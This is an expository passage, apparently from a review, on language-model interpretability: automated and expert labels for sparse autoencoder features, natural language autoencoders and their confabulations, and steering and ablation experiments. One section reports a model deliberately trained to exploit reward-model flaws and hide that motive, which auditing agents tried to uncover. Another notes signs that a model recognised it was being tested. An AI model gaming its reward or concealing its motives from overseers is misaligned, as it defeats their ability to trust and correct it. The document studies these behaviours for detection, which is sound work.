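In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder activated it at a different strength from the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51 percent of the time. If the strong and weak examples had shown the same pattern, it should have done little better than guessing. A label that fits the strong examples may therefore not fit the weak ones.

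Some features also fail to activate on texts that seem to fit their pattern. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They showed a language model 15 examples for a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. They left out the feature's label because, in early trials, including labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect some labels were too general.

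Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 94 percent responded to more than half of the new texts. The other 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar to the features' real examples, the researchers took 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature and mixed them with real examples and unrelated texts. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, rated 79 percent of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples.

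People who saw the examples would expect features like these to respond to the new texts, but the features don't, so the problem is not the label's wording. Better examples or a longer label might reveal a hidden condition, but if the failures to respond are arbitrary, there is no simple rule to learn. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, which is consistent with absorption causing some of these failures.

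The figure of 6 percent may be too low for features in general. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often stopped responding when the passage was shortened, which together made up about 79 percent of the features in the largest SAEs. They warn that these exclusions may have favoured simpler features.

### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, checked labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels using Paulo and colleagues' system. They rejected 19 of the 50, or 38 percent, for four reasons:

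- seven were too broad or too narrow;
- seven described the inputs to a feature that is easier to understand through its effect on the output;
- two were factually wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u";
- three were too long or unclear, including one that took 89 words to describe a pattern that the researchers described in 14.

Only nine of the 50 labels (18 percent) would clearly mislead someone about which texts activate the feature, because they were wrong or had the wrong scope. The two researchers also judged the labels against their own criteria. Because the sample is small, the failure rate for all of this SAE's labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 52 percent, even if the sampled features are typical. That is still a high failure rate for a method that many people rely on without checking.

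Experts then wrote labels for 27 features. They could test their own prompts and steer the model, and they tried to cover unusual cases and state the limits of each pattern. Their labels scored 58 percent on detection, while the automatic ones scored 85 percent. For one feature, the automatic label was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5 percent. The expert's label, which added "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature, scored 59 percent.

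Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels are more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. One label that scored below chance held up when they tested it by hand, which supports this view. But some of the experts' labels may simply be worse, or so full of qualifications that people couldn't apply them either. Having people predict activations from both sets of labels would help settle this. Until then, a high score from a language model can't be taken as a sign that a label gives people the most accurate concept.

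### Whether people can predict from a label

The best-known human studies of language-model features use ratings. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE features averaged 52.8. Features that mattered for two tasks averaged 62.3 and 81.5.

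This was good early evidence that people find SAE features clearer than neurons. But the raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and they rated each feature after studying its examples and writing their own description of it, without having to predict anything. The researchers running the study also noticed that raters often made the mistake of naming a topic, such as politics, and overlooking a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

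Paulo and colleagues had people read passages for 81 features and rate how well each feature's label described them, from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. These ratings correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.59, so automatic scores are a fair guide to whether people will find a label sensible. But agreeing that a label fits an active token is much easier than predicting from the label which token will be active.

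In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Feldhus and Kopf list many studies in which language models predict activations from labels. In the human evaluations they list, people mostly judge whether a label is correct, readable or plausible, or whether it matches a feature's effects. They note that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related fields, and suggest this is because it is difficult and expensive, and because researchers mostly write explanations for other experts.

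He and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests. Three people each saw labels for 50 features and chose which of two texts would activate each feature. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features (87 percent), compared with 25 expected from guessing. So people can use at least some labels to recognise new instances. But the test was small, and choosing between two texts is as lenient a test as choosing between two images.

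A clearer way of writing labels might help. The label "color" could mean that a feature responds to that exact word, to variants such as "coloring", or to words for particular colours such as "red". *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a notation that distinguishes these three cases and can specify a context, so that "Green" counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". In tests with a language model, labels in this notation scored about as well as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the two standard methods. The paper also reports user studies in which the notation helped people build accurate mental models of features. This fits the idea that people sometimes fail to understand a feature because ordinary phrases are ambiguous, not because the feature is beyond them.

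The evidence that language models can predict a feature's behavior from its label covers thousands of features in several models, but much of it comes from tests in which broad labels can still score well. There is a moderate amount of evidence that people find many labels sensible. The evidence that people can make predictions from labels is encouraging but limited, especially compared with Zimmermann and colleagues' much larger experiment with images.

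Cost alone doesn't explain the difference. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowd workers mark which images contained the concept named by a label, then compared their answers with neurons' activations. Evaluating 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $720. A similar study of language-model features would cost more, because passages take longer to read than images and grammatical patterns are harder to spot than objects. It would also need passages from across each feature's range of activation, as well as closely matched passages where the feature is inactive.

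## Whether text generated from activations describes them correctly

A description of several sentences might convey more about what a model represents than a label of a few words. Researchers now train language models to write such descriptions from an activation vector, without example texts. The best-known such system is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA describes whatever a layer represents at one token of one input, whereas a label describes one feature across many inputs.

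### How an NLA works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and outputs a vector that should match the original.

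Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and m, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.7.

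The reconstructor learns, by ordinary regression, to predict the activation from the text. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for each activation, and training raises the probability of the texts that led to better reconstructions.

This doesn't work if the verbaliser starts as an ordinary language model, which has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. Claude was given the passages but not the activations, so its summaries are guesses. They then trained both models on the summaries paired with the real activations. The warm start usually brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises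 it further, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries.

### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares vectors and does not measure what the text means. If the verbaliser wrote about Napoleon whenever the input was a recipe, and the reconstructor learned to decode this, the loss would be just as low. The text does not have to be readable either. In some early runs without the warm start, it became garbled even as the variance explained rose. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable but do not test whether it is true.

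*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) showed that such codes can develop. The experiment used texts made from templates, so the correct description of each activation was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording much less but still relied on the true statements, which suggests that the original pair had developed a private code.

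Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the NLAs for Claude. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased the texts, reordered them or translated them into French. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it doesn't show that the texts are true, since these changes would leave a false statement false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and saying what it does. Suppose a text links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is softening bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the text instead added that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would fall only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. A good reconstruction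 therefore shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that the rest of the text is correct.

### Evidence that the text is informative

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8 variance explained. Their texts also became more informative during training, on five tests whose answers Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 percent in accuracy at classifying inputs from the Opus 4.6 NLA's texts.

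In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got similar results with four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only an NLA's text identified properties of the input, such as its topic or tense, 79 to 86 percent of the time, and picked the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. The text therefore contains a lot of information about the input. But anyone who had the input could do these tasks easily, so the results don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader couldn't learn from the input.

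Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used rhyme to test whether the NLA's text picks out something the model uses. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the others were odd.

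The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. In another experiment, which avoids this objection, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the text captured a belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect on a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The model's behaviour was also fragile, and the experiment appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

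### Auditing agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model on their own. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An agent succeeded if it found the hidden motive behind such habits.

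Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the target's training data, while agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's training texts contained nothing about the supposed flaws, but both of its halves started as copies of the target and so began with the target's knowledge.

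The result is promising but depended on the layer. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Having an NLA mainly helped agents connect the habits to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied "Taboo" models, which keep a secret word. They gave a verbaliser the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried.

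### How much of the text is false

Researchers call the false statements in these texts confabulations. To count them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare statements from the Opus 4.6 NLA with the input. Haiku rated 64 percent of statements about themes as plausible, compared with 28 percent of those about particular entities and 24 percent of those about details such as quotations. Most false statements were related to the input. For example, the text generated for a passage about a dynasty might include a king of that dynasty who does not appear in the passage.

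Lek and colleagues found even more confabulation in the four released NLAs, where the input contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of assertions. These figures include statements that the input neither confirms nor rules out, so they overstate how many assertions were false. But many were clearly wrong. For example, one passage gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three names, all wrong.

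The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. It might have been expected to fall, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld note that, in the deletion test, removing a false but related statement did more harm than removing an unrelated one. They infer that the score rewards closeness to the activation, and that true statements do well because they are usually the closest.

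Dingeto's audit of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the text's general subject. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific statements one at a time and found that reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent of them. The real share is probably higher, since the method missed most cases in a check where the activation was known to contain a topic. Still, paraphrasing the texts barely harmed reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it.

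A different reward can reduce the problem. The usual reward does not increase when a text adds certain kinds of true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average to zero, so the text doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess. In Flow-NLA, an alternative by Lek and colleagues, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to help remove the noise, so knowing that the direction is either left or right helps. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions from 78 to 61 percent, and the texts stayed about as informative.

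### An NLA trained to start from falsehoods

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how far an NLA depends on the summaries in its warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the ordinary way. For another's warm start, they asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude also judged how many of each NLA's statements about 1,000 new passages were true.

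| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained after full training | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

More than 99 percent of the statements from the NLA that started from falsehoods were implausible, but it eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's texts became less plausible during reinforcement learning, while its reconstructions improved.

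The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that a small amount of truth may be enough for a high score. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, and an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached 0.67. The second is that the falsehoods may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode, like the private codes in Dingeto's experiment. Both may be partly right, and in either case a high score gives little reason to believe any particular sentence.

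The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. Even the ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the results may not apply to larger models. But comparing these two NLAs supports the same conclusion, because the one for Opus 4.6 produced more plausible texts while explaining less of the variance (0.61).

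Training removes statements that don't help reconstruct an activation, but not necessarily false ones. When the researchers had Claude end every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's texts within 100 training steps. The texts have a limited length, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to identify an activation.

### Whether the text gives causes

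Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether NLAs help readers understand why a model did something. They collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to see what changed it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses for a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once.

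Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted which edits would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with an NLA, labelled SAE features, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The NLA's texts usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

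This seems to conflict with the success of the auditing agents. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a motive or secret word added by training tends to stand out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. When the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, a text that mentions it adds nothing new. The auditing results may therefore be weak evidence about behaviour that nobody planted.

NLAs may still suggest ideas worth testing. The texts helped Anthropic's researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. To check whether the NLA had been necessary, Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models. For each behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the correct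 cause in at least six of ten attempts.

Another difficulty with activation oracles is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10 percent. An NLA gets no question about the particular case, so a theme in its text is somewhat stronger evidence.

### Using verbalisers to describe single features

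NLAs are trained on whole activations, which usually combine many features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) instead gave a verbaliser the direction of a single SAE feature. The texts were reasonable for some features, and nobody knows why this works. When they did the reverse and gave the reconstructor a feature's existing label, it almost always produced a vector very different from the feature's direction.

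Another researcher tried this across two models, using a linear map fitted on 1,000 sentences to convert 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B into directions in Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's verbaliser then described the converted directions. Its descriptions were clearly more similar to the ones Qwen's own verbaliser wrote for the same features than to the ones written for other features. But Gemma's verbaliser described a feature labelled "food and recipes" in Qwen as being about preparing mushrooms, which is the right theme but too narrow.

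Meng and colleagues trained a verbaliser to describe SAE features. At its best, its descriptions agreed with existing labels for 52 to 80 percent of features, depending on the test set. Agreement was lower in later layers and smaller models, at times below 10 percent. The existing labels came from top-activating examples, so agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct. When the researchers combined a feature for love with one for coffee, the verbaliser wrote "love of coffee". It can evidently extract some information from a direction, but this result doesn't show which texts activate either feature.

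### Themes to check by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA texts for themes rather than individual statements. They give more weight to statements that recur at several nearby tokens, because these are more often true. They also use other methods, such as steering or searching the training data, to confirm what they find.

This is sound advice when another method is available, but Šekrst and Geld object that one is often missing in the cases that matter most. For example, Anthropic reports that NLA texts for 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test, compared with less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations. The signs generally became less common when researchers made test prompts more realistic. That would happen if the model recognised tests, but also if it only represented how artificial a prompt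 looks, and there is no independent record of what the model believed.

Even an accurate text describes a single activation and doesn't specify which other inputs would produce a similar one. Readers would have to work that out, and we don't yet know whether people can do so from NLA texts, because language models did nearly all the reading and judging in these experiments. For now, the texts give people themes to investigate, but not a concept whose scope they know.

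## What causal explanations tell people about a feature

Labels mostly describe when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

### Steering, ablation and patching

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at one layer, then let the model continue from there:

h′ = h + αd

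Here h is the original activation vector, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the feature. In a variant called clamping, researchers set the feature to a fixed value in the SAE's code and rebuild the activation from the edited code. Because an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds the reconstruction error back so that only the feature changes.

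Ablation sets a feature to zero. Patching replaces its value, or some other part of the activations, with the value from a different input. The vector (1.2, 2.2, 0.8) from the earlier example combines direction A = (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 2 with direction B at strength 1. The interventions change it as follows:

| Intervention on A | Strength of A | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (1.2, 2.2, 0.8) |
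| Steering with α = 3 | 5 | (3.0, 4.6, 0.8) |
| Ablation | 0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Patching in 0.5 from another input | 0.5 | (0.3, 1.0, 0.8) |

Ablation shows what a feature contributes on a given input by removing that contribution, so ablating an inactive feature has no effect. Steering shows what the feature can do, even on inputs that would never activate it.

Ronge and colleagues recount that Anthropic's researchers have used steering to check features' labels. On this reasoning, a feature deserves the name "coffee" if strengthening it makes the model write about coffee. The inference rests on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the feature also responds to coffee, that the model still works in its usual way during steering, and that the effect is specific to the feature's direction.

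### Repeating Anthropic's experiments on Llama

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public SAEs, one for each layer, each with 32,768 automatically labeled features.

The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas and mojitos, but with the feature at a steering coefficient of 2 it wrote about coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Steering also worked for some abstract features. Strengthening one for regret and mourning made the model continue a cheerful opening about summer in a sorrowful tone.

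Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally completed with "coffin". When they steered the feature with a coefficient of −20, the model used words like "casket" instead. The feature apparently responds to the token "coff" and promotes it, whatever the word means. Steering revealed this only because the researchers chose a prompt about a funeral, and prompts about drinks could have made the label look correct.

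The SAEs contained more than 150 features whose labels mentioned coffee, including five in layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguished these five, the researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each one, such as "Urban roast bar" for a feature about café culture. Only two of the five sets activated the intended feature more than the other four. One feature, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects.

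Steering also depended heavily on its strength:

| Feature label | Opening | Coefficient | What the model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | My favorite sport is | 0 | baseball |
| | | 1 | soccer |
| | | 2 | tennis |
| effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 5 | coffee |
| | | 6 or 8 | tea, and only later coffee |
| pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | 0 | hummingbird |
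| | | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

These are selected examples, so they show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. The researchers also used a single random seed. A slight disturbance can change which word a model picks, so the switch from baseball to soccer may have been unrelated to the tennis feature. Testing this would require many outputs at each strength.

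### What activates a feature and what it does

The inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes can differ even when steering works well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

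Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a feature's label describes its effect on a model's output. They strengthened the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts, mixed the resulting texts with two sets produced by strengthening random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the language model chose correctly 49 percent of the time with labels written from passages that activate the feature, and 57 percent with labels written from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked better still.

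The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For the rest, one label was a more general version of the other, or the two described complementary aspects of the feature. The comparison used only labels that had passed tests on both sides, so it may overstate how similar the two kinds usually are.

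Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored what activates a feature separately from how the feature affects the model's output. They listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes when fed straight into the model's output layer. A feature gets a high input score if the tokens that activate it most are on this list, and a high output score if strengthening it makes the listed tokens more likely. Few features in Gemma 2 2B or 9B scored high on both. One feature was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Someone who had correctly learned what activates this feature would have predicted the wrong effect.

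High output scores were most common in the last third of the layers. This seems to conflict with Ronge and colleagues' finding that late layers have little influence, though the two studies used different models. The output score also counts only a fixed list of tokens, so it could miss a feature that changes the subject of a whole passage.

### AxBench and the replies to it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from existing SAE labels, then steered the models toward these concepts as the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if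 any rating is zero.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 |
| Steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Steering with an SAE feature | 0.165 |

Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, whichever steering method the researchers used.

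In a variation, Wu and colleagues picked the SAE feature that best detected each concept in a set of labelled texts. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. So a feature can detect a concept well but be a poor way to produce it.

Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to the labels, and two later studies tried to choose features better. Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores and got SAE steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. Their scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 before they removed any features, so not all of the gain came from choosing better ones. Removing features also removes their concepts, whereas the scores for the other methods cover every concept.

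Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags that people had given posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. For several subject areas, SAE steering then did about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Also using the output score to choose features made little difference. A feature that was active on posts with a given tag usually had the matching effect too.

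This result is more encouraging for labels than the "primary" example. However, the researchers kept only the 50 best matches in each subject area and ignored rare tags, so their features may be unusually clear. Topics may also be a favourable case, since a model reading about baseball will often go on to write about baseball. Features that detect a single word or grammatical pattern lack this built-in match between input and output.

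AxBench tests how well a method controls a model's output, and prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. A low score doesn't show that a feature has no meaning. The rating for including the concept is better evidence of whether a label fits than the overall score, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAE steering came close to prompting on that rating. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which is a reason for caution even when the right concept appears.

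### Activations that never occur naturally

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Even ordinary values can combine into an unnatural activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model's activations always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin, so no input could have produced it.

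Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions. A shift doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the later layers ignore it. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, and this pathway may happen to produce the answer the researchers expected.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used distributed alignment search, which learns to find parts of the activations that change the answer as predicted when swapped between inputs. On a task about gender, between 81 and 100 percent of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways.

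This shows that a correct answer is weak evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models contain such pathways. SAE features may be less vulnerable, because an SAE is trained to find directions that reconstruct activations, not directions with a particular effect. Researchers can also check for the problem. Liu and Chen could usually identify the misleading successes when the planted pathways pushed individual units' activations outside their normal range.

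### Different directions with the same effect

Suppose a model's tendency to write about coffee equals twice the value of neuron 1 plus the value of neuron 2, and neuron 3 has no effect. Adding (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) or (0, 2, 0) to the activations raises this tendency by 2, even though the first and third are at right angles. Someone who saw only the output could not tell which of the three directions had been added.

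Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. If some directions have no effect on the later layers' output, adding any of them to a steering vector does not change the vector's effect. The proof treats the later layers as linear, which is a good approximation only for small changes. The directions that have no effect can also vary from prompt to prompt, so testing on a wider range of prompts may distinguish vectors that look equivalent on a few.

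Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They made steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and added a random perpendicular direction to each. This changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. But most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions probably have little to do with politeness. In another test, two methods of finding a sentiment vector in Llama gave directions about 123 degrees apart, yet their steering results differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors with almost no effect on sentiment would also pass this test.

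According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), SAE features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. If features are named only for their effects, the same name may therefore fit several of them equally well, though the inputs that activate them may still distinguish them.

Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability, meaning how far the evidence narrows down the possible explanations. They compare it to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, prompts about drinks can't show whether a feature promotes coffee or the token "coff", but a prompt about a funeral can.

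### Which causal claims an intervention supports

An intervention supports a claim about the change that researchers made and the prompts they used. In the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, changing how often a model refuses doesn't show that researchers have found its refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. The same reasoning applies to a feature with the label "coffee":

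| Result | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the feature brings coffee into the output | The feature can have this effect at that strength on those prompts | The model normally uses the feature to write about coffee |
| Removing the feature makes coffee less common | The feature contributes to writing about coffee on those prompts | No other feature contributes |
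| Patching in its value from a prompt about coffee changes the answer to coffee | A difference in the feature's value can change the answer | The change took the model's usual route to that answer |

Researchers can also rerun the model on a single prompt with the feature changed. This shows what the change would have done on that prompt, but the results may differ on other prompts.

The results are more convincing together. If a feature is active on text about coffee, removing it makes the model mention coffee less often, and moderately strengthening it makes the model mention coffee more often on varied prompts, then the label is probably close. These tests cover both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, but they can't rule out a mismatch on untested prompts.

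### What causal evidence adds to a person's concept

Causal evidence matters most for causal relevance, one of the five criteria for a usable concept. The studies of steering leave largely open the separate question of whether people who have seen a feature's effects can predict the effect of a new change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had graduate students match labels to texts from steered models, and a language model did better than the students. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to notice subtle changes spread over several texts. Predicting such changes in advance is probably even harder.

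Causal evidence can help people distinguish similar features, but only if the features' effects differ, as they did for the three features labelled "references to coffee". People can't use it to recognise new inputs that activate a feature or to judge the feature's scope. For example, someone who knows only that a feature promotes talk of war has no reason to expect it to be active on a report about rival supermarkets.

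A feature's effects can still suggest which inputs to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B that had seemed never to activate, and wrote prompts using the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the main stream of activations between layers, and 9 percent of those from inside the layers. Testing such guesses against the feature's activations shows whether they are right.

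To reason with a concept of a feature, people usually need to know both what it responds to and what it promotes. Someone who knows that a feature responds to business competition and promotes talk of war can guess that weakening it will make a model less likely to call falling prices a "price war". They still don't know how the model gets from business competition to talk of war.

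## What structural and mechanistic explanations tell people about a feature

A mechanistic explanation describes the steps between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. A structural explanation describes only the feature's position among other features, but people can sometimes tell from that position what the feature is before they look at any examples.

### Seven days in a circle

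In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined the shape of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's activations put the days of the week in order around a circle, and another group's did the same for the months. Anyone who knows which points are Monday and Tuesday can name the other five without reading any of the text that produced them.

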